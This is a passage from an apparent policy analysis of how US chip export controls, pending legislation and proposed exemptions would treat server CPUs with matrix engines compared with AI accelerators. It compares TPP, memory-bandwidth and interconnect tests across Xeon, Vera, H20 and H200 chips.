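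H.R. 6875, the House version before the U.S. Congress, excludes chips that are not "designed or marketed for use in data centers". This exclusion doesn't help server CPUs, but it is broader for desktop and workstation chips than the one in 3A090 because it has no upper limit on TPP. Intel's 86-core workstation chip, the Xeon 698X, has a TPP of 5,918 if an exporter calculates it at the chip's highest AMX clock. If Intel doesn't market the chip for data centres, it would fall outside the bill, but 3A090 would still apply.

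Licensing could also be suspended temporarily. PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, an automated summary of the House bill, describes a block on all licences for covered chips until 14 days after the government sends Congress a national security strategy. If that provision becomes law and the exporter's calculation puts a Xeon above the threshold, a Chinese telephone company could not get a licence for it during that period, even for a harmless use.

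Mast filed a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act as an amendment with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June. In July, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the act into the Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time. Politico called this a significant endorsement, as relayed by Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

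Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the supporters needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, along with two other chip bills. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law in some form. However, Nvidia got a similar measure removed from the previous year's bill, with help from the White House. This time, senators questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, on the day Scott gave his approval, and Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

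The final version may be less strict on CPUs than the early drafts. Faisal describes an 18-month ban on chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, and a 30-day period in which Congress could block licences for other advanced chips. Even the largest planned Xeon has far less throughput than a B200, so it would presumably be grouped with the other advanced chips. Intel would then face a month's wait and some political attention for each licence, but no ban.

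### Why a number in a statute is harder to change

BIS can change 3A090 by publishing a rule, which can take effect the same day, but it can change an act of Congress only where the act allows it to.

Both versions of the Overwatch Act would let officials raise the thresholds after a delay, which starts when the strategy reaches Congress rather than when the act becomes law. The House bill sets the delay at 18 months and requires a majority vote of an interagency committee on export policy, according to PolicyRisk. A Senate draft sets it at 24 months and leaves the decision to the head of BIS. If the government delivered the strategy in June 2027, BIS could first change the thresholds in December 2028 under the House bill and in June 2029 under the Senate draft. Intel plans to launch Diamond Rapids in 2027 and Coral Rapids in 2028, so both would probably be on sale before BIS could make any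 change.

BIS could also widen the definition more easily than narrow it, because Mast's amendment covers any chip that falls under 3A090 or meets the act's own thresholds. Lowering a threshold in 3A090 would immediately bring more chips under the act, but raising one would not release any chip that meets the act's own thresholds.

According to PolicyRisk, the House bill would have exporters calculate TPP under 3A090 as it stood on 15 December 2025. BIS might later revise its technical note so that CPU makers use the clock speed a chip can sustain during matrix work, which would lower the 6980P's TPP from 6,711 to an estimated 4,474. But the revised note might not count under the bill, because it would be newer than the version the bill refers to. It would be safer for BIS to issue guidance on how to read the existing note, which it could do now.

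Congress could pass another act. But in the 1990s, a measure that required only a report and a six-month wait kept Apple's Power Mac G4 under an outdated limit for months. A wait of 18 or 24 months, starting from a report that officials may deliver late, could last through a whole generation of server CPUs.

### CPUs with the matrix engines turned off

If the rules don't change, CSET expects American CPU makers to develop versions for China with key vector or matrix extensions disabled. Chip companies have already made reduced versions of AI chips for China. CSET lists six from Nvidia, including the A800, H800 and H20, as well as Intel's versions of its Gaudi 2, Gaudi 3 and Data Center GPU Max.

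Turning off AMX alone would keep Intel's largest CPUs outside the controls for several years, even if core counts double again. Without AMX, the 6980P's TPP is 524 at its base clock and 839 at its all-core turbo, below every threshold in 3A090. A 256-core Diamond Rapids would have a TPP of about 1,311 at 2.5 GHz, if its vector units do as much per cycle as today's. It would need to run at 4.58 GHz to reach 2,400, the lowest threshold that matters for a CPU of that size.

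Intel could leave a few matrix engines on, but it would gain little. At 2.5 GHz, a 256-core chip can have at most 30 working engines and stay under the 2,400 threshold, because the vector units in the other 226 cores still count. Software would then have to send matrix work to the right cores, and most customers would prefer identical cores.

Intel has already removed a feature from a finished design, for reasons unrelated to exports. Its 2021 Alder Lake desktop CPUs had large cores with AVX-512 vector hardware and small cores without it, and Intel decided not to offer the AVX-512 instructions. According to CSET, Intel first disabled them through microcode, the updatable code inside a processor, and later physically fused them off. Intel can therefore sell the same die with and without a feature instead of designing a new die for each market.

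If an exporter disabled the engines with microcode alone, BIS could argue that they still count, because other microcode might turn them back on and 3A090 requires counting the highest rate that is theoretically possible. A blown fuse is permanent, so Intel would almost certainly choose fuses for a model sold in China.

The customer's ordinary programs would run as before, and a language model would still write answers for a single user at nearly the same speed. Reading long prompts and serving large batches would be slower, in theory by up to eight times. The buyer would keep the general-purpose processor but lose most of the AI throughput, which is close to what the controls are meant to achieve.

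BIS may restrict a Xeon sold without AMX, as it restricted the A800 when it dropped the interconnect condition in 2023. But the A800 kept all of the A100's arithmetic throughput and lost only some of its interconnect bandwidth. A Xeon without AMX lacks most of the arithmetic throughput that BIS measures, so BIS would have less reason to object. AMD, Amazon and Nvidia do not currently need to make such a version, because their server CPUs have no separate matrix engine.

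### What Intel could lose in China

CSET puts the revenue at stake at 27 percent of Intel's total, the share that came from China in 2023. That share rose to about 29 percent in 2024, even though the chip controls were in force all year.

Both figures cover all of Intel's products, including laptop and desktop chips, its biggest business, so neither measures how much Intel would lose if its fastest server CPUs needed licences. They also assign revenue by billing location, so a processor that a factory in China puts into a laptop for Europe counts as Chinese revenue. Intel's data-centre and AI division had sales of about $12.8 billion in 2024. If China accounted for the same 29 percent of those sales, its share was about $3.7 billion, or 7 percent of Intel's total revenue. Only a fraction of that came from CPUs near the thresholds, and Intel could keep much of that fraction by selling versions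 without AMX.

The current shortage of server CPUs further reduces the loss from export controls, because a company with more orders than it can fill can sell a controlled Xeon to another buyer. Once supply catches up with demand, losing a Chinese order will cost the company more.

### Chinese CPUs

Chinese buyers have domestic alternatives, and CSET names Loongson, Alibaba's T-Head and Huawei's HiSilicon as designers. It expects companies to switch partly out of caution, before any rule affects the CPUs they use. A bank that plans to keep its software for ten years may not want to depend on a supplier that the US government could cut off, even if the supplier's current CPU has a TPP of only 900.

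Beijing has also been discouraging purchases of American CPUs, for its own reasons. In December 2023, the Chinese government published purchasing guidelines that steer official bodies towards computers with "safe and reliable" processors. The approved list had 18 CPUs, including designs from Huawei and Phytium, but none from Intel or AMD. Private companies such as Alibaba aren't bound by the guidelines and can still buy Xeons. But Intel would be losing government customers in China even if BIS abolished its thresholds, so the controls don't account for all of its lost sales.

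American policy adds to the pressure to raise the thresholds. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's reaction in July, when the three chip measures entered the defence bill. A limit that covered ordinary servers would support the claim that the United States means to hold back China's whole economy, and would help Chinese officials who want companies to buy domestic chips.

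But switching is hard. Software for Intel's and AMD's x86 instruction set doesn't run directly on Huawei's Arm-based CPUs or on Loongson's, which use their own instruction set. Chinese designers also need somewhere to make the chips. Since November, a foundry in Taiwan has generally needed a licence to ship them an advanced CPU. Chinese factories need chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron to expand production, and the MATCH Act, a companion to the Overwatch Act, would restrict sales and servicing of those machines.

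CSET points out that nearly all CPUs also depend on an instruction set or core design that belongs to Intel, AMD or Arm, or that comes from a supplier of RISC-V, an open instruction set. If BIS keeps CPUs under the controls, CSET recommends that it also restrict Chinese designers' access to such licences, since a Chinese company could otherwise license a fast core and build the CPU that Intel may not sell. The restriction would do little about designs that Chinese companies already have, such as Huawei's server CPU with a matrix engine in every core. A Chinese customer who wants that feature may choose Huawei's CPU over a Xeon from which Intel has removed AMX.

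## Could general-purpose processors be exempted?

BIS could exempt general-purpose processors by adding a note to 3A090, as it did in 2023 for most gaming GPUs. The hard part is the wording, because most descriptions of a server CPU also fit some chip that BIS wants to control. The most workable version would exempt only the throughput of a chip's CPU cores, and only up to a ceiling.

### What an exemption would change

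CSET gives arguments for and against an exemption but doesn't choose between them. An exemption would let Chinese companies buy more chips that can run AI models. They could then move some of that work from AI chips to CPUs and use the freed AI chips to develop new models. But keeping the controls reduces American CPU makers' sales and encourages Chinese customers to switch to domestic designs.

At today's thresholds, it makes little difference to China whether the 128-core Xeon 6980P is controlled or exempted, because a company that can't get one can buy two 48-core Xeons instead. At 2.5 GHz, the pair has a combined TPP of 3,932, close to the 6980P's 4,194 at its base clock, and neither of the smaller chips is likely to need a licence. The decision will matter more from about 2028, when mid-range Xeons probably reach the lighter tier and this substitution stops working. Even then, a cloud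 company serving the public would free few GPUs by buying Xeons, because CPUs do best with small batches.

### Exempting "CPUs" by name

The shortest exemption would be a statement that 3A090 does not apply to CPUs. BIS already uses the word "CPU" in its list of examples for 3A991.p, but an exemption would need to define it, because chip makers would have a strong reason to call their products CPUs.

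Exempting every chip that is called a CPU could exempt chips built to train neural networks, such as Tesla's D1. CSET counts the D1 as a CPU, and it does consist of 354 small processor cores that each run their own instructions, but it relies on separate host computers to run an operating system. Tesla advertises 362 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 5,792. That is higher than the TPP of the A100, the AI chip that only just met the 4,800 threshold in 2022.

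Prodigy, the other unusual chip that CSET counts as a CPU, fits that label better. Tachyum markets it as a "universal processor" that can do the work of both a CPU and a GPU. According to CSET, every core contains a large matrix processor. An exemption for CPUs by name would almost certainly cover Prodigy, although it would be more useful for AI than an ordinary server CPU if it performs as Tachyum says.

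AMD's MI300A combines 24 CPU cores and a GPU in one package. The package has a TPP of about 15,690, almost the same as an H100's, and the CPU cores contribute at most about 180 of that. CSET's database sensibly labels such products by whichever type of processor performs the most AI operations per second, which makes the MI300A a GPU.

The same CSET rule classifies Nvidia's Grace Hopper, which joins a 72-core CPU to a GPU related to the H100 on one circuit board, as a GPU. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would control it even without that rule, because the GPU is a separate chip and the board falls under 4A090, the companion entry for computers and circuit boards. In 2023, a commenter asked BIS to exclude computers that contain only one controlled chip. BIS refused because buyers could use such computers to get around the chip controls.

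CSET's rule would not identify a CPU that a designer has turned into an AI chip. Intel's matrix engine takes up about 12 percent of a core. A designer could start with the area of 128 such cores, keep 16 ordinary cores, and fill the rest with matrix engines attached to those cores. About 949 engines would fit, and at 2 GHz they would have a TPP of about 31,000, nearly twice that of an H100. Power limits or a shortage of data would probably keep the chip far below that rate in practice, but they would not lower its TPP, which is a theoretical peak. Since all the matrix arithmetic would take place in CPU cores, CSET's rule would label the chip a CPU.

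### Testing what the chip can do

BIS could instead exempt any chip that can start an operating system and run ordinary programs without another processor. The H100 and the D1 would not qualify, because both need a host. Xeons, Vera and Prodigy would be exempt, but so would the MI300A, which needs no separate CPU. A core that can run Linux takes up very little of a modern die, so the designer of an AI chip could add one just to qualify.

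The test therefore needs a second condition that limits the matrix hardware. Limiting the throughput of each matrix engine would not separate Intel's CPUs from Nvidia's H100, because Intel's AMX engine performs 1,024 8-bit multiply-accumulates per cycle, and so does each of the H100's 528 tensor cores.

A limit on matrix throughput relative to ordinary arithmetic would not work either, because by this measure the Xeon is slightly more specialised for matrix work than the H100. AMX gives a Xeon core eight times the TPP of its vector units. The H100's tensor cores have a TPP of 15,832, which is 7.4 times the roughly 2,144 of its ordinary 32-bit units.

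BIS could also limit the share of a chip's core area that matrix engines take up. A 20 percent limit would exempt Intel's CPU, at 12 percent, but not the redesigned CPU, at 89 percent. But a fixed share would allow more throughput with every new manufacturing process, because more multipliers fit into the same area.

It would also be hard to check. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) tells exporters to calculate performance density using the area of the whole logic die, including any memory built into it, and to count every layer in a stack of logic dies. An outsider can estimate that area from a photograph. Measuring one block inside each core requires the design file, and the designer would have to decide where the block ends, such as whether to include the tile registers that make up about a quarter of Intel's engine. A CPU that implements ACE by reusing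 its vector units has no separate multipliers to measure.

### Testing what the chip is for

The exemption for gaming GPUs depends on what the maker designs and markets the chip for. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the exemption was meant to keep the new thresholds from "increasingly" covering chips that aren't for data centres. CPU makers similarly worry that the thresholds will cover their server chips.

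An exemption by name is too loose, but the existing wording is too strict to exempt server CPUs, because data centres are their main market. It also applies only up to a TPP of 4,800, which Intel's flagship is about to pass. Tesla, Tachyum, AMD and Nvidia designed all the other hard cases for data centres too, so the existing wording would exempt none of them.

The narrower definition of a data centre proposed in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) would still include the largest buyers of server CPUs. It is based on shared access to applications and data over a complex network of computing and storage, and was meant to separate data centres from "edge" sites, where AI runs close to its users. But a cloud company's halls of ordinary Xeons also provide shared access, so they would meet the definition too.

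BIS could replace "for use in datacenters" with "for use in AI". Intel would fail that test today because it advertises AMX as an AI feature, but it could pass by changing its marketing without changing the chip.

A test based on how customers use the chip would be harder to game. The November 2026 rule offers a precedent, since it exempts commercial recommender systems from the new data-centre control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could do the same for CPUs that run databases or websites. But a customer can switch a CPU from a database to a language model by loading different software. BIS has also said that China's policy of merging civilian and military development makes it much harder to identify purely civilian transactions. An exemption based on use might work for a few large operators that keep records, but would hardly work for thousands of small buyers.

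### Exempting the cores, up to a ceiling

Two changes would fix most of the problems with the operating-system test. One is to exempt only the throughput of the CPU cores. The MI300A would then remain controlled because its GPU would still count, and the designer of an AI chip could not avoid the controls by adding a core that runs Linux.

The other change is to add a TPP ceiling, like the 4,800 in the exemption for gaming GPUs. BIS already uses a TPP of 21,000 in its licensing policy for China. A ceiling of 21,000 would exempt a 256-core Diamond Rapids with today's matrix engines, which has a TPP of 10,486 at 2.5 GHz, but not the redesigned CPU, which has a TPP of about 31,000.

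| Chip | Exempt CPUs by name | Exempt chips that run an operating system | Exempt chips not for data centres | Exempt CPU cores up to 21,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon 6980P | exempt | exempt | not exempt | exempt |
| Tesla D1 | arguable | not exempt | not exempt | not exempt |
| Tachyum Prodigy | exempt | exempt | not exempt | depends on its TPP |
| AMD MI300A | arguable | exempt | not exempt | not exempt |
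| Nvidia Grace Hopper (its GPU) | not exempt | not exempt | not exempt | not exempt |
| CPU that is mostly matrix engine | exempt | exempt | not exempt | not exempt |

BIS could get a similar result by giving CPU cores less weight, as the older APP measure does for ordinary processors. If it counted only a third of their TPP, a CPU would reach the 4,800 threshold at an unadjusted TPP of 14,400.

Either version would leave a gap. A chip with 483 AMX cores at 2 GHz would match the H100's TPP and fall below the 21,000 ceiling, and its designer could add HBM. A ceiling of 12,000 would rule that chip out, but an Intel CPU with 293 cores at 2.5 GHz would also reach it, perhaps before 2030. BIS would then have to revise the ceiling regularly, which it has never done with the thresholds in 3A090.

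### What the chip industry has asked for

The industry's main trade body has asked for several exclusions that would help some CPUs, but in its comments on the 2023 rule, it didn't ask for CPUs to be excluded by name. This may be partly because it represents makers of AI chips as well as CPUs.

In January 2023, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) warned that fixed thresholds could cover laptops, phones and even cars as chips improved. It pointed out that governments had eventually stopped controlling consumer encryption and other products that had become too common to control, and asked whether the new thresholds would change over time. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied to comments like this that some parameters might need re-evaluating, but made no commitment.

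In October 2023, BIS asked for comments on how to limit 3A090 to chips that raise concerns about training large AI systems. In January 2024, the Semiconductor Industry Association proposed a mass-market exclusion based on an existing rule for software. The exclusion would cover chips that shops sell from stock without restriction, including online, and that buyers can install without much help from the supplier.

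The proposed exclusion might well cover the 6980P. Intel already lists that chip as having mass-market approval under the encryption rules, which use a similar retail test. But the exclusion has no performance limit, so it would exempt the fastest gaming GPUs, and the maker of an AI chip on a plug-in card could try to qualify by selling the card through an online shop.

BIS did not take up the idea. In April 2024, the Semiconductor Industry Association repeated the request in *SIA Comments on Corrections and Clarifications IFR*, among the comments it said BIS had not yet addressed.

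After BIS introduced the foundry presumption in January 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked it to exempt chips with fewer than ten billion transistors. That would help makers of small chips but cover hardly any server CPUs, because at 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of only 100 square millimetres holds ten billion. The association also asked BIS not to count "dummy" transistors, which designers add only to keep the chip's surface even during manufacturing. Among large CPUs, only those near the limit would benefit from this change.

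The Semiconductor Industry Association made its broadest complaint in April 2025, about the AI Diffusion Rule. *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) objected that the rule would require licenses worldwide for "a vast array of mainstream computing products", whatever customers used them for. BIS has since withdrawn most of that rule, but the thresholds that determine which products are covered have not changed.

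### CSET's advice if the controls stay

If BIS keeps CPUs under the controls, CSET recommends three measures. The easiest is guidance on how to calculate a CPU's throughput, including whether to use the base clock or a boost clock. BIS could publish this in a page or two. The guidance would settle the Xeon 6980P's tier, which currently depends on which clock the exporter uses.

The foundry presumption has largely overtaken the second measure, a warning sign for foundries that doesn't depend on HBM.

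The third measure would restrict licences for instruction sets and core designs. CSET argues that this matters more for CPUs than for AI chips, because most AI chips use an instruction set their own designers created.

This would be the hardest of the three to enforce. Anyone can use the RISC-V instruction set without a licence, so BIS could restrict only finished core designs from companies within its reach. Arm is British, so a lasting restriction on its designs would probably need Britain's cooperation.

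### Notices, guidance or silence

BIS could make CPUs easier to export without exempting them. NAC, the licence exception that requires notice, already covers data-centre chips in the lighter tier. The exporter tells BIS the chip's TPP and density, the quantity, the customer and the expected use, and attaches a datasheet showing how the maker markets the chip. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to object. The exception doesn't cover military customers.

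That procedure suits a few large orders of GPUs better than the ordinary trade in CPUs. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), each notice can name only one end user, a distributor can't be a party to it, and approval applies only to the exporter who sent it. These rules are poorly suited to a Chinese bank that wants three servers from a local dealer. BIS has also declined to publish a list of eligible chips, because its decision also depends on the buyer and the quantity.

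The Semiconductor Industry Association called NAC "effectively a new license requirement" and suggested a single review of the product and customer, followed by annual reports. It also wanted NAC to cover data-centre chips that have a TPP below 4,800 but are in the stricter tier because of their density. That change would not help large server CPUs, because their density is so low. The US-China Business Council (USCBC) made a more modest request for subcategories on the control list that show which products qualify for NAC.

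Extending NAC to server CPUs with a TPP above 4,800, which currently need a full licence, would be more useful to CPU makers. BIS would still have to define a CPU, but a flawed definition would do less damage than in an exemption because BIS would see each order and could refuse a suspicious one.

The licensing policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed in January 2026 is another option in theory. The 6980P is far below both of the policy's limits, a TPP of 21,000 and a DRAM bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. But BIS wrote the conditions with Nvidia's H200 in mind. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment. The exporter must also certify that sales to China won't delay orders from American customers, which Intel could hardly do during the current shortage of server CPUs. Exports from outside the United States don't qualify, and BIS's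 summary of the rule limits it to chips that were on sale in the United States when the rule was published, which, read literally, excludes Diamond Rapids.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could also publish an interpretation that leaves CPUs out. In 2023, it said it had never meant the controls to cover telecommunications equipment such as routers, but it reasoned that routers belong in a different category of the control list. In another reply, it said that 4A090 covers only general-purpose computers, which excludes a DNA sequencer, for example. A server with a Xeon is a general-purpose computer, so the same reasoning counts against exempting CPUs. Changing the text of 3A090 would be safer than reinterpreting it.

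Guidance on clock speeds would avoid this problem, but it would help Intel's flagship only briefly. If it counted the speed a chip can sustain during matrix work, it would probably keep the 6980P out of the stricter tier, but not a 256-core Diamond Rapids, which passes the 4,800 threshold at only 1.14 GHz.

Saying nothing is the easiest course for BIS, but it leaves each company to classify its own chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association has complained that unclear rules lead companies with similar products to different conclusions, which distorts the market. A cautious CPU maker could lose Chinese orders to a bolder one. Silence will also become riskier for Intel's largest chips in 2027, when they will exceed 4,800 at any plausible clock speed.

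Congress may soon limit what BIS can do on its own. The published drafts of the AI Overwatch Act set their own performance thresholds and do not exempt CPUs. Even if BIS had exempted a server CPU from 3A090, the Act would still cover it if its TPP were above 4,800, at least until officials could raise the thresholds.

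## Would limits on memory and interconnect separate CPUs from AI chips?

A limit on memory bandwidth would separate today's CPUs from most AI chips if BIS controlled only chips that exceeded both that limit and a compute limit. A limit on interconnect bandwidth would not, because a large Xeon can exchange data with other chips faster than Nvidia's H20 can. But since 2024, US officials have mostly used bandwidth to bring more chips under control. A draft bill before Congress also uses bandwidth this way, and it would probably cover ordinary server CPUs, even those without a matrix engine.

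### The 600 GB/s condition

The first version of 3A090 covered only chips that met the compute threshold and whose links to other chips totaled at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) counted both directions and every input and output except links to volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. DRAM and HBM are both volatile, so a designer could make a chip's memory much faster without bringing the chip closer to the 600 GB/s limit.

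A chip's links are also easy to slow down. Nvidia made the A800 by cutting the bandwidth of the A100's NVLink, its own connection between GPUs, from 600 GB/s to 400 GB/s without reducing the chip's arithmetic speed. It made the H800 from the H100 in the same way, so Chinese companies could buy a chip with more than three times the threshold TPP without a licence.

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it had learned that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It therefore dropped the interconnect condition. CSET notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that condition. In the same document, BIS told a commenter who wanted a definition of the transfer rate that it was keeping the parameter. The new text of 3A090 doesn't contain it, so the reply was probably a drafting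 mistake.

### HBM and the H20

In December 2024, BIS began requiring a licence to send separate stacks of HBM to China. The control covers stacks with a memory bandwidth density (bandwidth divided by area) above 2 GB/s per square millimetre, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor* (2024). An HBM3 stack that supplies 819 GB/s from about 120 square millimetres has a density of 6.8, while an ordinary DDR5 memory chip that supplies 6.4 GB/s from about 100 square millimetres has a density of 0.06. The densities differ by a factor of about 100, so there is little doubt about which side of the threshold a product is on.

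This control doesn't extend to HBM inside a finished processor, which falls under the processor's own classification, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A Xeon Max, an Intel server CPU with HBM in the package, therefore doesn't need a licence just because of its memory. But a memory maker generally does need one to send the same stacks to a Chinese company that wants to build such a CPU.

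An exception lets American and allied companies send HBM with a density below 3.3 to packaging sites in China under certain conditions. When the site returns the packaged chips, the exporter has to check that the number of stacks matches the number sent. A discrepancy of more than 1 percent is a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before it ships the chips to their designer, or report to BIS within 60 days.

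The HBM control didn't affect Nvidia's H20, which was just below the compute thresholds. Its TPP was 2,368, below the threshold of 2,400, and its performance density was about 2.9, below the threshold of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more. Its memory bandwidth was 4,000 GB/s, higher than the 3,350 GB/s of the standard H100, which China couldn't buy.

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a securities filing that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a supercomputer in China. Fortune (2025) reported that AMD's MI308 needed a licence too. In its results for the quarter, Nvidia (2025) recorded a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase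 commitments.

The government imposed this requirement by notifying the companies, without changing 3A090. Press reports at the time gave the limits as 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth, or 1,700 GB/s for the two combined. The Senate draft of the AI Overwatch Act uses the same limits.

The government soon changed course. It allowed H20 exports in July 2025 and approved the H200 in December, according to *AI and the American Dream*, Senate testimony by Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power but only 20 percent more memory bandwidth.

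### The January 2026 review policy

The H200 decision led to the licensing policy of January 2026, which sets limits on both compute and memory bandwidth. BIS reviews applications to export a chip from the United States to China or Macau case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and the exporter meets the policy's conditions (Federal Register, 2026). If the chip reaches either limit, BIS still starts from a presumption of denial.

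The policy changes how BIS reviews licence applications, not which chips need a licence. A chip outside 3A090 needs no licence under that entry, whatever its bandwidth.

BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so BIS seems to have set both limits just above those figures. Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s, exceeds both limits.

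To qualify for case-by-case review, the applicant has to:

- report the chip's TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, amount of DRAM in the package and peak power use, and explain any changes to these since the chip's launch;
- show that the total TPP exported to China and Macau is no more than half of what American customers have received of the same product;
- certify that the exports won't delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from them;
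- confirm that the chips aren't for military or weapons use, and that no prohibited user will get remote access;
- describe the customer's security and screening, and list any remote users from China and seven other countries or territories;
- have an American laboratory with no stake in the sale test samples from each shipment.

A customer that rents out computing power also needs BIS's permission before giving a model trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

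The policy does not limit interconnect bandwidth or memory capacity, but the laboratory has to confirm both figures. BIS could therefore collect data for a future limit without choosing one now.

BIS also supplied the definitions that the 2022 rule lacked. DRAM bandwidth includes memory inside and outside the package, so the total for a Xeon Max includes both its HBM and its ordinary memory modules. Interconnect bandwidth covers all inputs and outputs in both directions, except links to other chips in the same package. It includes PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and the cards in a server. If a chip reaches DRAM through an interconnect, the exporter can count that bandwidth in either total but can't leave it out of both.

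### Five possible tests

The table applies these definitions to three CPUs and two AI chips. Both Xeons' TPP figures use the advertised base clock. The interconnect figures are the sums of the manufacturers' advertised links, but Vera's includes only its main link. The limits in the lower half are examples chosen to catch both the H20 and the H200.

| | Xeon 6980P | Vera | Xeon Max 9480 | H20 | H200 |
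|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 4,194 | about 1,081 | 1,743 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | 845 | 1,200 | 1,945 | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| GB/s per unit of TPP | 0.20 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.69 | 0.30 |
| HBM | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Interconnect (GB/s) | about 1,630 | at least 1,800 | about 1,020 | about 1,030 | about 1,030 |
| **Test** | | | | | |
| TPP of 1,600 and DRAM bandwidth of 3,000 | free | free | free | controlled | controlled |
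| TPP of 4,800 or DRAM bandwidth of 3,000 | depends on clock | free | free | controlled | controlled |
| At least 0.25 GB/s per unit of TPP | free | controlled | controlled | controlled | controlled |
| Any HBM | free | free | controlled | controlled | controlled |
| Interconnect of 1,000 | controlled | controlled | controlled | controlled | controlled |

Only the test that requires both high compute and high memory bandwidth gives the right result for all five chips. If either one is enough, the test covers the H20 but also covers any CPU above the compute threshold, so the 6980P's result would still depend on which clock speed the exporter used.

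A limit on bandwidth per unit of compute would not separate CPUs from AI chips, although the ratio seems a natural way to identify chips that generate text quickly. The H200 has so much arithmetic throughput that its ratio is close to that of the Xeon, a CPU. The ratio for Vera, another CPU, is more than three times as high, so any limit low enough to catch the H200 would also catch Vera.

A test for HBM is simple to apply and classifies four of the five correctly. The exception is the Xeon Max, which Intel designed mainly for scientific simulation. CSET's *A Growing Yard* notes that Intel added HBM to these CPUs to ease their memory bottleneck. They are a small part of the server market, so BIS could accept this error. A bigger problem is that AI chips can use other kinds of memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming GPU, gets 1,792 GB/s from graphics memory, almost as much as the Xeon Max gets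 from HBM and ordinary memory together.

Interconnect is the worst of the five tests. A GPU needs a few very fast links, but a server CPU has to connect to drives, network cards, GPUs and often a second CPU. The 6980P has 96 PCIe lanes, each carrying about 4 GB/s in each direction, so PCIe alone gives it 768 GB/s, which would have met the 600 GB/s condition of 2022. Its six links to other Xeons add about 860 GB/s.

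Leaving out PCIe wouldn't solve the problem. The H20 would then have 900 GB/s, the Xeon 6980P about 860 and Vera 1,800. A limit of 900 GB/s would narrowly exempt the Xeon but still cover Vera, which has the lowest TPP of the five.

### Settings that would work

A two-part test needs a compute limit no higher than 2,368 and a bandwidth limit between 1,945 and 4,000 GB/s to exempt all three CPUs and control the H20. If BIS were willing to control the Xeon Max, it could lower the bandwidth limit to just above Vera's 1,200 GB/s.

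The test also has to work for other AI chips. A limit of 3,000 GB/s would exempt the A100, whose fastest version has 2,039 GB/s, and the plug-in card version of the H100, which has about the same bandwidth and a TPP of about 12,100. Lowering the limit to 2,000 GB/s would cover both, but the Xeon Max would then be only 3 percent below it.

Nvidia's L40S is harder to separate from CPUs by memory bandwidth. This data-centre GPU uses graphics memory with a bandwidth of 864 GB/s, compared with 845 GB/s for the Xeon 6980P. Its TPP of about 5,860 puts it in the strict tier today. A memory limit that exempts the Xeon but still covers the L40S would have to fall within that 19 GB/s gap, which faster memory modules would soon close.

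BIS could reduce the harm by adding a compute limit that applies regardless of memory. It could control chips with a TPP of 12,000 or more, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if they also have at least 2,000 GB/s of DRAM bandwidth. This rule would classify all five chips in the table correctly. A 256-core Diamond Rapids with today's matrix engines would remain uncontrolled, because it has a TPP of 10,486 at 2.5 GHz and should have about 1,640 GB/s. If a designer filled a CPU with matrix engines to reach a TPP of 31,000, it would still be controlled.

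But the L40S would not be controlled. Neither would Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre GPU that has a TPP of about 1,940 and is controlled today only because of its performance density. Eight L4s together have about the same TPP as one H100, so buyers could again use many small chips in place of a large one, which BIS added the performance density limit to prevent.

### How designers could exploit a two-part test

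A company could split the work of running an AI model between two uncontrolled chips. Reading a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, and writing the answer takes a lot of memory bandwidth, so neither chip has to be good at both.

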